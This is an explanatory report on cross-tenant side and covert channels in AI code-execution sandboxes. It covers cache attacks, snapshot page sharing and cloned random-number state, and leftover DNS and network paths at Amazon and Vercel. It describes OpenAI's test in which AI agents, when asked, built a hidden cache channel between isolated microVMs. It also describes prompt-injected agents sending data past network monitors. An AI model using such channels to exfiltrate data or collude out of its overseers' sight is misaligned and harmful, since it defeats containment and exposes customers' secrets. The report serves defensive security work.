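In August 2025, researchers disclosed an attack called L1TF Reloaded. The original L1TF dates from 2018 and affects Intel processors up to the Coffee Lake generation. Newer Intel processors have a hardware fix, and cloud providers protect the older ones with software.

The software measures clear leftover data from a core's nearest cache before a virtual machine runs, and prevent different customers from using the same core at the same time. This stops one customer from reading another's data in that cache. However, the host's kernel may still run on the core whenever the customer's virtual machine makes a request to it.

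In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues found a harmless-looking piece of code in the Linux kernel that fills this gap. With the right request, an attacker could make the kernel speculatively load almost any part of the host's memory into the cache. The kernel code didn't reveal the data, but L1TF let the attacker's virtual machine read it. Each weakness had seemed safe to leave unfixed because nobody had shown a practical way to combine them on a real cloud.

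On Google's cloud, the attack recovered the complete private key of a web server in another virtual machine in 25 of 28 runs. It took 14.2 hours on average. About three-quarters of that time went to finding a starting point in the host's memory, which could take anywhere from half an hour to three days. Reading the key took less than half an hour. A Google defence that the company hasn't described publicly corrupted about half of the leaked bytes, but the attack could detect errors and try again.

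Hertogh and colleagues also ran virtual machines that put heavy loads on the cache, disk and network. The attack still succeeded in all ten runs and took 15.2 hours on average, so the added load made little difference. For safety, all the tests used rented hosts with no other customers. Google and Amazon confirmed that their shared hosts have the same hardware and software, but the tests did not measure how hard it would be for an attacker to get onto the same host as a chosen victim.

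On Amazon's cloud, the same attack read some of the host's own data but nothing from other virtual machines. Amazon keeps customers' data out of the memory that the host kernel can normally reach, so the kernel had no customer data to load. Google agreed that the attack posed a direct threat to its customers and paid a reward of more than $150,000. It has since added a similar separation on the affected processors, and both companies have installed a Linux patch that removes the code Hertogh and colleagues used.

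The patch deals with that piece of code, but similar code is common and hard to find automatically. Google tried to remove such code from this part of the kernel in 2020 but missed this example. Older processors also remain in use. Hertogh and colleagues estimate that four of Amazon's ten general-purpose Intel machine types, and four of Google's 20, may run on processors with the L1TF flaw. Researchers have also found other flaws that leak data within a core, including one in AMD processors in 2025, so the problem isn't limited to old chips.

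### VMScape reads the program that runs the virtual machine

*VMScape* (Graf, Rüegge and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a different target, QEMU, a widely used program that, like Firecracker, runs on the host and provides a virtual machine with its disk and other devices. The attack lets code in the virtual machine influence predictions that the processor makes while running QEMU, and so leak QEMU's memory.

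This is possible because the processor doesn't fully separate the host's predictions from the virtual machine's. According to the researchers' summary, quoted by Openwall (2025), all AMD Zen processors, including the latest Zen 5, have this flaw. The paper's abstract, reproduced by Semiconductor Engineering, also lists Intel's Coffee Lake. On a host with an AMD Zen 4 processor, the attack read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second and could expose a virtual machine's disk encryption keys.

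News reports differ on how long the whole attack takes. SC Media gives less than 13 minutes, including 128 seconds to read the key, while OODA Loop's *VMScape* gives about 18 minutes. Either way, the attack is far quicker than L1TF Reloaded. SC Media also reports a 43% success rate, so an attacker might need several attempts.

In September 2025, Linux developers released a fix that clears the processor's stored predictions after the virtual machine has run and before a program such as QEMU resumes. Graf and colleagues found that this has little effect on performance in common situations. According to Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025), existing protections can deal with the problem on Intel processors, and the company's engineers were working with Linux developers to apply them.

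The published leak came from QEMU, so it doesn't show that Firecracker would leak in the same way. But Firecracker also runs as an ordinary process on the host and uses the same Linux virtualisation system, so operators of either have good reason to install the kernel fix. A service that gives each tenant a separate microVM could still leak secrets held by the host program that manages the microVM.

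### An attack on Cloudflare Workers took seconds

The most direct successor came in August 2026. Cloudflare Workers runs customers' short JavaScript programs near their users. Each program runs in a language-level isolate, and one process can hold programs from thousands of customers.

To make such attacks harder, Cloudflare had given programs only a coarse clock, which stood still during calculations, and had prevented them from running several threads. It also monitored processor activity for patterns typical of Spectre and moved each suspicious program into its own process. An earlier attack had leaked only two bits a minute, so it seemed unlikely that anyone could steal much before Cloudflare isolated their program.

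Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, leaked data at up to 12 bits per second on the production service, with 99.16% accuracy. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit secret takes about 21 seconds, compared with just over two hours at the earlier rate. They used one of their own programs to take a login token from another of their programs. Two of the researchers work at Cloudflare.

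With no local clock available, the attack requested the time from a separate program over a network connection. These readings were far too imprecise to show a single cache access, so the researchers repeated and enlarged the effect until it lasted milliseconds. Even a clock on a server about 1,200 km away worked. The most accurate clock available to an attacker ran in a Cloudflare container on the same machine. Most sandboxes for AI-written code run ordinary Linux programs that can read a precise local clock, so their operators can't expect much protection from hiding the time.

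Random placement offered little protection either. Cloudflare ran one main process per machine, and a request from the attacker could start the victim's program in that process. Schwarzl and colleagues could get two of their own programs into the same process in about a second. They also kept a program running for at least five hours, and sometimes more than 20, although a single run is normally limited to 30 seconds of processor time. The program's ordinary network activity hid the pattern that Cloudflare's detection system was designed to detect.

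Cloudflare responded by restricting which memory a program can reach during speculation, improving its detection system, and using a processor feature to separate tenants' memory within the process. It found no sign that anyone had used the weakness against customers. The result matters most for services that run many tenants' code in one process. It doesn't show that the same attack would cross from one container or microVM to another.

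### Processor frequency and shared GPUs

An attacker may also learn something useful without reading any of the victim's data. A processor's clock frequency changes with its load, power use and temperature. If the effect is large enough, sandboxed code that can read the frequency, or estimate it by timing a fixed calculation, could compare the changes with recordings of known programs. This technique, called workload fingerprinting, could suggest that a neighbour is running a particular database or training a model. Telling apart a few known programs takes much less information than recovering a key. A script that a model has just written would be harder to identify, because the attacker would have no recording of it.

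Graphics processors (GPUs), which many AI programs use for large calculations, raise the same issue if two tenants share one. The tenants then share the GPU's own caches and memory connections, so one tenant's work can affect how quickly the other's runs. This doesn't affect a sandbox without a GPU, and a sandbox with a whole GPU to itself has no neighbour on it at the same time. None of the attacks described above used a GPU, so their leak rates don't indicate how much an attacker could learn from a shared one.

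### How far short lifetimes protect AI sandboxes

Many AI sandboxes last only minutes, and the median lifetime of microVMs on DeepSeek's platform was 15.5 minutes. L1TF Reloaded would rarely finish in that time, because the steps after finding a starting point took more than three hours on average. The Cloud Run attack needs only 19 seconds, so it would finish easily, and VMScape might also finish in time.

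The attacker's sandbox can often outlast the victim's. A limit on idle time, such as Code Interpreter's, doesn't end a sandbox that stays busy, and Park showed that a background process in ChatGPT's sandbox could run for hours. Schwarzl and colleagues kept a program running far beyond its apparent limit. But an attacker can't extend the life of the victim's sandbox, so that is usually the stricter limit on the attack.

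Because sandboxes are cheap, an attacker can partly make up for this by starting hundreds, keeping the ones that run on useful machines and abandoning the rest, although the cost rises with each one. Whether this helps depends on how long the secret lasts. If a customer's file exists only in one ten-minute sandbox, attempts the next day are useless, but if the same access token appears in every sandbox the customer starts, the attacker can keep trying until one attempt works.

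An attacker targeting a typical AI workload also lacks one advantage that the Cloud Run attacker had. A web service will repeat the same operation on secret data whenever a stranger sends a request. A sandbox analysing someone's spreadsheet usually accepts no requests from strangers and may handle each piece of data only a few times, so it is a poor target for attacks that watch the cache. These limits give less protection against an attack like L1TF Reloaded, which can make the host load the victim's memory even while the victim is idle, as agents' sandboxes are most of the time.

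The attacker's privileges matter too. In L1TF Reloaded, the attacker had full control of a virtual machine and installed a modified kernel to speed up the leak. Weissman and colleagues assume that Lambda customers don't have such control. A code-execution service that chooses the guest kernel and keeps programs from administering it is therefore harder to attack, unless the program can first take over that kernel.

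Ordinary resource caps might also hinder timing attacks. Weissman and colleagues suggest that a memory limit could make it harder to displace a neighbour's data from the cache, and that a processor limit could interrupt attacks that need sustained activity, but they didn't measure either effect. Firecracker comes with no particular control-group limits, so any benefit would depend on how the operator sets them.

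The evidence suggests more concern about tokens and other long-lived secrets than about a file that passes through a sandbox once, and more about isolates and older, poorly patched hosts than about up-to-date microVMs that each serve one tenant. The apparent lack of published attacks on commercial AI services is weak evidence that those services would resist one, because research has concentrated on general cloud platforms. An attack might also go unnoticed. Hertogh and colleagues tested L1TF Reloaded on Amazon's and Google's production systems for several months, and both companies told the researchers that their monitoring had never detected it.

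## Does sharing memory or snapshots between sandboxes leak data?

Services save memory and start sandboxes faster by giving many of them the same starting data. If tenants share a copy of something private, an attacker can use timing to check a guess about what another tenant has stored, but can't read memory they know nothing about. A service can avoid most of this risk by sharing only public files, such as those of the operating system. Measurements published in October 2026 suggest that this keeps nearly all the savings.

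Copying a running sandbox also creates a risk because the copies may start with the same random-number state and so generate the same encryption keys.

### Why sandboxes start as copies

To start a sandbox from nothing, a service has to boot a kernel, load a language such as Python and run any set-up code. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) reports that booting a microVM on Amazon's Lambda typically takes about 200 milliseconds. Lambda keeps some microVMs ready to hide this delay. Loading and preparing the customer's code typically takes between 20 milliseconds and a minute.

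With a snapshot, the service does this work once, saves the result and starts each new sandbox as a copy. Firecracker can restore a snapshot in as little as 4 milliseconds. Brooker (2022), an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains that Lambda's snapshots include the memory, the state of the virtual devices and the contents of the processor's registers. Google Cloud combines snapshots with pools of ready sandboxes for coding assistants that must start in under a second.

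Copies of a sandbox can share memory through copy-on-write. A computer divides memory into pages, usually of 4 KB, and each sandbox has a table showing which physical page holds the data at each address. At first, every copy's table points to the same physical pages, which are read-only. When a sandbox tries to change a page, the kernel makes a private copy of the page for it to change and points its table there, while the other sandboxes keep using the original.

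Suppose 100 sandboxes start from a 500 MB snapshot and each changes 50 MB. Together they need 5,500 MB (500 MB for the shared pages and 5,000 MB for the private copies), compared with 50,000 MB without sharing. The same technique works for disks. Cortex, a software company, gives the example of a 40 GiB disk image in which most agents change only a few files.

Deduplication goes further by finding identical data even when sandboxes created it separately. If two customers install the same package, the service can keep one copy for both. *SnapShare* (Kondrashov, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that duplicates made up 43.9% of the data stored in snapshots of 17 small cloud programs, not counting empty pages.

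### How a shared copy confirms a guess

A host may keep recently used snapshot pages in a local cache and fetch others from storage elsewhere in the data centre. If all tenants share the cache and it holds one copy of each distinct page, an attacker can put a guessed page in its own snapshot and time how long the page takes to load. If it loads quickly, another tenant has probably already fetched an identical page.

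This delay is much easier to measure than the processor-cache delays described earlier. A fetch from remote storage takes about a millisecond, roughly ten thousand times as long as a read from main memory. Encrypting the stored pages doesn't hide the difference, because the attacker measures only time.

When a host deduplicates the memory of running sandboxes, an attacker can time writes to detect shared pages. Writing to a shared page takes longer than writing to a private one, because the kernel must copy the page first.

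Suppose a page in the victim's snapshot contains a standard letter that the attacker knows word for word, except for a four-digit PIN. The attacker prepares 10,000 versions of the page, one for each possible PIN, which take up about 40 MB. The version that loads quickly contains the right PIN. The attacker never reads the victim's page, but one of the prepared versions has to match all of it.

The attack soon becomes impractical as the number of possibilities grows. If the letter also contains an unknown eight-digit account number, the attacker has a trillion versions to try. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. The most exposed secrets are therefore those with few likely values, such as a common password or a yes-or-no medical result on an otherwise predictable page. An attacker could also check whether someone has a known file.

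An attacker who can influence how the victim's data is laid out in memory may be able to guess a longer secret in pieces. Eight unknown bytes on one page have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. If the attacker can shift the data so that each page tested has only one unknown byte, finding all eight takes at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses.

A fast response also doesn't show which tenant has the page. In the cache example, each test loads the guessed page into the cache, so repeating the test soon afterwards would give a fast response even if the guess was wrong.

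Kondrashov and colleagues cite attacks on memory deduplication going back to 2013 and note that Firecracker's developers recommend turning deduplication off when tenants need strong isolation.

### Sharing only approved content

According to Kondrashov and colleagues, Lambda shares nothing between different tenants' snapshots, so its hosts may hold many copies of the same operating-system data. Their system, SnapShare, is designed to remove these duplicates without letting tenants test guesses about each other's private data.

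In the threat model, the attacker is a tenant who can run any code in its own virtual machine, influence what goes into its snapshot and measure timing on the victim's host. The attacker can't read the victim's memory or the provider's internal cache records. The provider is assumed to be trustworthy, including in its decisions about what to share.

When a customer deploys a program, SnapShare compares each page of its snapshot with pages from sources the provider has approved, such as the guest operating system. It shares a page between tenants only if the whole page matches. All other pages stay private, including pages from approved files that have since changed and identical pages that two tenants happen to have. In the PIN example, none of the attacker's 10,000 pages would match an approved source, so the victim's copy would not make any of them load faster.

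SnapShare deliberately allows one kind of leak, in which a tenant may be able to tell that a neighbour uses an approved component, such as a particular software library. This could help an attacker if the library has a known security flaw. The provider can withdraw approval for the component. Kondrashov and colleagues suggest a procedure for this but didn't test it. Their security claims also don't cover secrets inside approved files, or programs whose use of shared pages depends on a secret.

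SnapShare decides whether two pages match by comparing short MD5 digests. MD5 is an old algorithm, and attackers can construct two different inputs with the same digest. To exploit this, an attacker would probably also need influence over the approved content. Using a stronger algorithm or comparing the full pages would remove the concern.

The table compares SnapShare with systems that keep every program's data separate, the best of which is Sabre, and with one that shares everything. The start-up times are for a program that encrypts text, with all its data coming from remote storage.

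| Sharing policy | Remote storage, as a share of full snapshot size | Host cache needed, relative to Sabre | Start-up and run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate data, fetched in fixed chunks (similar to Lambda) | 17.5% | 4.39 | 121.2 ms |
| Separate data, with the pages needed at start-up grouped together (Sabre) | 18.5% | 1.00 | 54.4 ms |
| SnapShare without container images | 12.6% | 0.69 | 44.3 ms |
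| SnapShare with approved container images | 11.2% | 0.62 | 43.4 ms |
| Everything shared (unsafe) | Up to 6% less than SnapShare | About 3% less than SnapShare | 43.8 ms |

Sharing private data too would therefore save very little. SnapShare also improves on Sabre more in storage than in speed. Across all 17 programs, it reduced start-up time by only 6.1% on average and 27.5% at best. When Kondrashov and colleagues replayed request patterns from 700 programs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with a 4 GB cache on each host, SnapShare reduced the slowdown of the slowest requests by 10% compared with Sabre and 29% compared with the chunk-based system.

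These tests measured performance and included no attempted attacks. Most of the programs ran in virtual machines with 512 MB of memory. Sandboxes for coding agents often contain more software, and on DeepSeek's platform most images served only a few sandboxes in each job, so the savings for coding agents could be quite different.

### Sharing memory between AI agents

Systems that train AI agents often run many attempts at the same task, so they can easily share memory between attempts. *Venus RL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system, VenusRL, that does this. In tests, the system ran eight attempts at each task, all starting from the same environment template, a snapshot that contains the task's code and tools.

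The first sandbox to use a template page loads it into a shared pool, and the other sandboxes in the group then use the same physical page through copy-on-write. VenusRL shares pages based on their origin in the template and never searches memory for matching content, so if two sandboxes later write identical data, each keeps its own copy. The PIN test therefore wouldn't work on data written after the sandboxes start, because VenusRL never merges the victim's page with the attacker's guess.

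Page sharing contributed only part of the savings. Zhang and colleagues filled a host with 400 GB of memory with sandboxes made from one template, the most favourable case for sharing. E2B's standard software fitted 100 sandboxes because it reserved each one's maximum memory. Admitting sandboxes by actual memory use raised the number to 743, and adding page sharing raised it a further 22%, to 905.

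Zhang and colleagues require that one sandbox's changes stay invisible to the others and that a compromised sandbox can't corrupt the shared pages. They discuss page sharing between sandboxes working on the same task, but not between tenants who distrust each other. They make no claim about timing leaks between customers, so their account isn't evidence that VenusRL has such a leak.

The 2026 paper *Memory Compression for High-Fanout Agent Sandboxes* presents AgentZip, another system for AI agents. According to Li and colleagues, who compare it with TideSand, AgentZip saves space by finding data that a sandbox has in common with its template or with other sandboxes. It compresses memory while an agent waits for the model, and loads pages early to reduce delays when the agent resumes.

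Li and colleagues don't say whether AgentZip looks for common data across different tenants' sandboxes. An operator needs to know this about any system of this kind, because compression can't reveal whether another tenant holds the same data if the system compares data only within each tenant's sandboxes.

### Copies that produce the same random numbers

A snapshot can also spread a secret directly. If an access token is in memory when the service takes the snapshot, every copy will contain the token. AWS's *Working with snapshots*, a guide for customers who run their own applications in Lambda microVMs, warns that any secrets or unique identifiers created before the snapshot will appear in every microVM started from it.

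Random numbers cause a less obvious version of this problem. Programs usually generate them with an algorithm that turns a short, unpredictable starting value, called a seed, into a long sequence. The algorithm is predictable, so two copies with the same internal state produce the same sequence. If each then creates an encryption key in the same way, the keys will be identical.

To exploit this, an attacker would need a sandbox made from the same snapshot, where they could run the generator to see which numbers the victim's copy was likely to produce. They wouldn't need to share a host with the victim or time anything. A stranger can't normally start a sandbox from a Lambda customer's private snapshot. But if a code-execution service starts every user's sandbox from one common snapshot, any user can get such a sandbox.

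*Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* cites successful attacks that used repeated snapshots against TLS 1.0, an old version of the encryption that protects web traffic. It also notes that some widely used encryption methods fail if a program reuses a supposedly unique number with the same key.

Repeated random numbers can do harm even without an attacker. Two copies may give different database records the same identifier, or a user who runs a simulation in 100 sandboxes may get one result 100 times. Programs also wait a random time before retrying a failed request so that they don't all retry at once. Copies that choose the same delay will retry together, which makes bursts of demand on a host more likely.

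The main defence is to tell the guest kernel that it is running in a new copy. The UAPI Group's specification *UAPI.14 VMGenID* describes a random 128-bit identifier that changes whenever someone clones a virtual machine or restores it to an earlier state. The guest can then reseed its random-number generator. Corbet (2022) reported in *Random numbers and virtual-machine forks* that Jason Donenfeld, who maintains Linux's generator, was working on a solution. According to Firecracker's change log, Linux has supported the identifier since version 5.18, and Firecracker later added support on x86 processors.

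This protects random numbers that come directly from the kernel. But many programs and cryptographic libraries take a seed from the kernel once and then run their own generator. Chalios (2022) noted in *#snapsafe* that these generators still produced identical numbers after cloning, even with the new Linux feature. *Firecracker's Entropy for Clones* likewise says that the protections it describes cover only the kernel's generator.

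A code-execution service that runs Python could have this problem. To save time, it might take its snapshot after starting Python and loading common libraries. If one of those libraries has already seeded its own random number generator, that generator will start with the same sequence in every user's sandbox. A program that asks the kernel for each random number doesn't have this problem, provided the kernel has received a new seed.

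*Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* proposes two ways to protect programs that have their own random number generators. In the first, a program marks memory for the kernel to erase before the snapshot, which forces its generator to get a new seed and can also keep secrets out of the snapshot. In the second, programs get a counter that changes after cloning, and the service can wait until they have responded to the change before sending them work.

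AWS currently tells customers to create identifiers, secrets and random values only after each microVM starts, and to replace any that already exist. It also recommends libraries that get their randomness from the kernel, and provides a modified version of OpenSSL that works safely with snapshots. Code-execution services have to do much of this before the user's program runs, because an AI model writing a short script has no indication that its sandbox is a copy.

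## Can two sandboxes that should be separate exchange messages?

Two sandboxes on the same host can often exchange messages even if they have no network connection and share no files. A program in one sandbox slows down a program in the other at chosen moments, and the second program reads the pattern of delays as a message. Researchers have built such covert channels between virtual machines on Amazon's cloud. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had built one between microVMs when asked to. Many covert channels are slow, but even a slow one may be able to send an encryption key in seconds.

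Covert channels between sandboxes matter mainly when a service has deliberately cut a sandbox off from the network, because a program with open internet access can simply send the data. Services sometimes leave a network path open despite this isolation, and that path is usually easier to use than a timing channel. Security companies reported such gaps in products from Amazon and Vercel in 2026.

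### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program needs the data to do its job, so the customer can't deny it access. Lampson's confinement problem is how to stop the program from passing the data to the program's owner. He pointed out that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, usually leaves the customer with no evidence.

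A sandbox running AI-written code can be in the same position. It might hold a company's sales records and a program that follows instructions hidden in one of the files. Whoever hid the instructions has the role of the program's owner, and might use another sandbox on the same host to receive the records.

Lampson listed several ways for a confined program to leak data to its owner. The simplest is to leave the data in a file that the owner can read later. If file locks prevent one program from writing to a file while another reads it, the confined program can also signal by opening and closing a file without changing its contents. The owner learns whether the file is open by trying to write to it. The customer's bill can carry a few bits too, if the owner gets a copy. The program can also switch between calculating and using the disk, and its owner can watch the effect on the machine's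 speed.

Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for effects like the last one. Researchers now use it more broadly and distinguish storage channels from timing channels. In a storage channel, the sender changes stored state that the receiver can check, such as whether a file is open. Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* describes a timing channel as one that conveys information by when something happens rather than what happens. The distinction isn't always clear. Whether the host has a file's data in memory is stored state, but a program may have to time a read to discover it.

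An operating system can close many storage channels by giving each program its own copy of what they would otherwise share. Timing channels are harder to close because programs on one machine have to share something. Lampson noted that a program can send a message through any effect it has on the machine's speed, however small. A smaller effect only makes the message slower. Blocking such a channel completely could take a lot of resources, so he suggested limiting how much it can carry, which takes fewer, for customers who can accept some leakage.

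### Why cooperation makes the job easier

A covert channel is easier to build than a side channel because the sender sends the data deliberately. It can produce the strongest signal its resource caps allow, use a code arranged in advance with the receiver, repeat anything that gets lost and add extra bits for correcting errors. The Cloud Run attack described earlier depended on a weakness in an outdated cryptographic library. A covert channel needs no such weakness because the sender already has the data, so careful cryptographic programming doesn't prevent it.

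The attacker's main difficulty is therefore getting a cooperating program into the sandbox that holds the secret. Prompt injection is one way to do this.

Cooperating agents can also end up on the same host more easily than an attacker can reach the host of one particular victim. If a service places sandboxes at random on 160 hosts, two particular sandboxes have a 1 in 160 chance of sharing a host. But if 16 agents are cooperating, each in its own sandbox, the chance that at least two of them share a host is about 54% (this is the birthday problem). The agents would still have to find out which of them shared a host, for example by sending test signals.

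### How much can a noisy channel carry?

Other activity on the host disturbs the signals, so the receiver will misread some of them. Information theory gives the most data that two programs can reliably send through such a channel. For a channel that sends ones and zeros, the formula is

C = R(1 − H(p))

C is the capacity in bits per second, and R is the number of signals the sender transmits each second. The error probability p is the chance that the receiver mistakes a one for a zero or a zero for a one. H(p) measures how much of each signal's information the errors destroy:

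H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If there are no errors, H(p) is 0 and the channel carries R bits per second. If half the signals are wrong, H(p) is 1 and the capacity is zero, because the receiver can do no better than guess. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that ones and zeros are equally likely to be misread. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) uses this measure to evaluate covert channels in computer memory.

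Suppose a sender transmits 1,000 signals a second and the receiver gets 5% of them wrong. H(0.05) is about 0.286, so the capacity is 1,000 × (1 − 0.286), or about 714 bits per second. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key takes 0.36 seconds to send and a 1 GB file takes about 130 days.

Real programs don't quite reach this capacity, especially with short messages, but a simple method is enough to send the key. If the sender transmitted each bit nine times and the receiver took the majority value, the transfer would take 2.3 seconds and deliver the whole key correctly about 99% of the time.

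The next table shows how long different channels would take to send data. The fastest rate comes from *Hello from the Other Side* (2017), which reported an error-free cache channel of more than 45 KB per second between virtual machines on Amazon's EC2 cloud.

| Capacity | 256-bit key | 100 KB document | 1 GB file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | 4.3 minutes | 9 days | About 250 years |
| 714 bits per second | 0.36 seconds | 19 minutes | 130 days |
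| 360,000 bits per second (45 KB per second) | Under 1 millisecond | 2.2 seconds | 6 hours |

Limiting a channel's rate can protect bulk data without protecting keys. If a service cut the channel to 1 bit per second, a large database would take too long to leak, but a 256-bit key would leak in about four minutes. To keep the key from leaking within 15.5 minutes, the median lifetime of DeepSeek's microVMs, the service would have to hold the channel below about 0.28 bits per second.

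Documents fall in between. At 714 bits per second, a sandbox could send about 83 KB in 15.5 minutes, enough for a long report in plain text. A sender can also choose the most valuable parts of a file and compress them before sending. If an attacker had 100 pairs of sandboxes, with each pair on its own host and sending part of the 1 GB file at that rate, the transfer would take 1.3 days instead of 130.

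### Which shared resources can carry a message?

Almost anything that two sandboxes compete for can carry a message, including the resources that let one sandbox slow another.

| Shared resource | What the receiver notices | Demonstrated between virtual machines? | Sandboxes that share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-level cache | Its data has left the cache, so reads are slower | Yes | All classes on the same processor |
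| Memory bus | Memory responds more slowly | Yes | All classes on the same host |
| Deduplicated memory | Writing to a merged page takes longer | Yes | All classes, if the host merges their pages |
| Host's store of recently read files | A file loads faster if the sender has just used it | Yes | All classes, if they use the same file on the host |
| Kernel locks and tables | An operation fails or has to wait | Usually not applicable | Mainly containers on the same kernel |

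**Processor caches.** Some cache channels require the sender and receiver to share memory, such as a common software library. *RogueRFM* (2025) explains that Prime+Probe doesn't, because the sender only has to push the receiver's data out of the cache. Keeping every microVM's memory separate therefore doesn't remove this channel. The 2017 result on EC2 is the strongest measurement because it came from a commercial cloud and the channel was fast enough to carry a working remote-login connection. The hardware is old, so the exact rate may not apply to current hosts.

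Oh and Sasaki (2026), in *Exploiting Decompression Latency for Covert Channels in Inter-Line-Compressed LLCs*, examined a proposed cache that saves space by combining two pieces of data into one. Combined data takes longer to read, so a sender can signal a receiver by controlling whether the receiver's data is combined. This channel is faster than Prime+Probe because one part of the cache can carry several bits at once and each bit needs fewer memory accesses. The cache is a research design, so the result is a warning to chip designers and not evidence about existing hosts.

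*RogueRFM* also reviews older memory channels that worked between two virtual machines. One briefly locked the connection between memory and the processor, which slowed all memory access. Another relied on memory deduplication. A service can turn deduplication off, but sandboxes on one host can't easily avoid sharing the connection to memory.

Recent research has found that programs can communicate through a defence against RowHammer, an attack in which a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that bits change in neighbouring rows. New chips can prevent this by pausing some accesses while they refresh the rows at risk. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* shows that a sender can trigger these pauses deliberately and a receiver can time them. A pause can block a whole section of memory, so the two programs don't have to use the same row. The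 tests ran two programs on a simulated computer, not in virtual machines or a real cloud, and the programs had precise clocks and instructions for removing data from the cache.

*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a timing channel between separate graphics processors (GPUs) that passes through the host's memory. Giving each tenant a whole GPU may therefore not be enough to separate them.

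**Files and disks.** The kernel keeps recently read file data in spare memory, called the page cache, to speed up later reads. If two sandboxes use the same file on the host, one can signal the other by reading it, because the other can then detect that its own read is faster. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) tested this with Docker containers, gVisor, ordinary virtual machines, and Kata Containers running on three microVM engines, including Firecracker. The stronger engines added delays and made the timing less regular, but didn't remove the cause of the leak.

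This channel depends on the sandboxes sharing a file that the host can cache, which can happen when a service starts many sandboxes from one disk image. A service that gives each microVM a separate disk file may be less exposed than one that uses the same engine with a shared image.

Lampson's file lock has many modern equivalents in the kernel. Containers on one kernel share limits on open files and network connections, which Yang and colleagues used to stop a neighbour's work. A sender could in principle use the same limits to signal, by filling and emptying a shared kernel table while the receiver checks whether its own requests succeed. This would be a storage channel, so the receiver wouldn't need a precise clock. MicroVMs and gVisor are less exposed because they share fewer of these tables.

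### OpenAI's test with its own agents

Specialists built the published channels above. OpenAI tested whether AI agents could build them too, to find out whether the sandboxes it uses to train and evaluate models would contain its most capable models. It reported the results on 23 October 2026 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, the agents ran in separate microVMs on shared hosts, with no network connection between them and no shared files they could write to. OpenAI gave them made-up secrets to exchange. The agents agreed on a code, and one sent its secret by displacing data from the processor's cache while the other timed how long the data took to reload.

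The agents also used three other channels. One agent sent signals through shared storage by alternating bursts of writing with pauses. In another test, the agents signaled by competing for processor time, but they shared a container, so this isn't evidence that a message crossed between virtual machines. The third channel used a store of digital certificates in the offline copy of the web that OpenAI had built for training.

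OpenAI gave the agents source code, configuration details and documents describing possible weaknesses. In most of the communication tests, it also told them which channel to use or how to encode messages. 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, describes one exception, in which the agents received only a broad list of weaknesses and worked out the channel and the encoding themselves.

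The tests are good evidence that capable models can turn a known weakness into a working channel, and that OpenAI's microVMs didn't prevent it. Because the models were asked to communicate, the tests don't show that agents would choose to do so secretly on their own. Most of the channels were slow and hard for the models to exploit, and Tom's Hardware gives no transmission rates, so we don't know how long it would have taken to send a key or a document. OpenAI also spent far more on the tests than an ordinary attacker would. It used hundreds of billions of tokens across all its containment tests, including attempts to reach the internet.

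A real attacker wouldn't necessarily need agents at both ends. Tom's Hardware gives the example of an agent in a cloud sandbox that follows injected instructions and sends data to an ordinary program on the same machine. A network monitor wouldn't detect the transfer because the data never crosses the network. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that, as part of its response, OpenAI added checks for signs that models are trying to collaborate.

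### Network paths that services left open

A leftover network path lets two sandboxes exchange messages without the shared host, measurable signal and error correction that a timing channel requires. If both sandboxes can reach the same outside server, they can exchange messages through it, even from different data centres. A single sandbox can also use the path to send data straight to an attacker.

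**Amazon Bedrock AgentCore** Code Interpreter runs AI-written code in Firecracker microVMs. Amazon originally said that its Sandbox network mode offered "complete isolation with no external access". The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that programs in this mode could still make public DNS queries, which computers use to look up the address for a name such as example.com. BeyondTrust showed that these queries were enough for an outside server to send commands into the sandbox and get data out.

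The attacker first had to get code running in the sandbox, for example through prompt injection. The damage depended on what the customer had allowed the sandbox to access. BeyondTrust warned that this access could be broad, because a default role in Amazon's starter kit could read all the files in the customer's S3 storage and all the passwords and keys in its secrets store.

BeyondTrust reported the problem in September 2025. Amazon introduced a fix on 1 November but soon withdrew it, and in December decided to change its documentation instead. When BeyondTrust published the finding in March 2026, Amazon replied that the service was "operating as expected". It said DNS was available so that sandboxes could use S3, and that customers who needed complete isolation should choose VPC mode, in which they set up a private network themselves. The Hacker News reports that Amazon also recommended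 a DNS firewall, which blocks lookups of unapproved names.

The two companies agreed that DNS queries could leave the sandbox, but disagreed about whether this was a defect. Amazon explained why a sandbox needs to look up S3 addresses, but not why it also needed to look up names that an outsider controlled. Amazon itself had rated the problem's severity 7.5 out of 10. But the withdrawn fix suggests that blocking those lookups without breaking customers' work was harder than it sounds.

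Unit 42 reached the same finding in separate research published in April. Amazon closed the path in Sandbox mode on 15 April 2026, about a month after BeyondTrust's publication. The technical blog haitmg.pl reported that, in an independent test, Sandbox mode was much more restrictive but VPC mode was still vulnerable if the customer hadn't added a DNS firewall.

**Vercel Sandbox.** The cloud company Vercel lets customers limit a sandbox to a list of approved destinations, which its *Sandbox firewall* guide calls a critical tool for preventing data theft. According to Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, the same list applies to DNS, which should close the kind of gap that BeyondTrust found at Amazon.

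In October 2026 the security startup AIR reported a different gap. Smalley (2026) explains in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the filter controlled the sandbox's own connections but not what an approved server did afterwards. While checking a digital certificate, an approved server could contact an unapproved one and pass data to it. The sandbox never connected to the unapproved server directly, so nothing looked wrong to Vercel.

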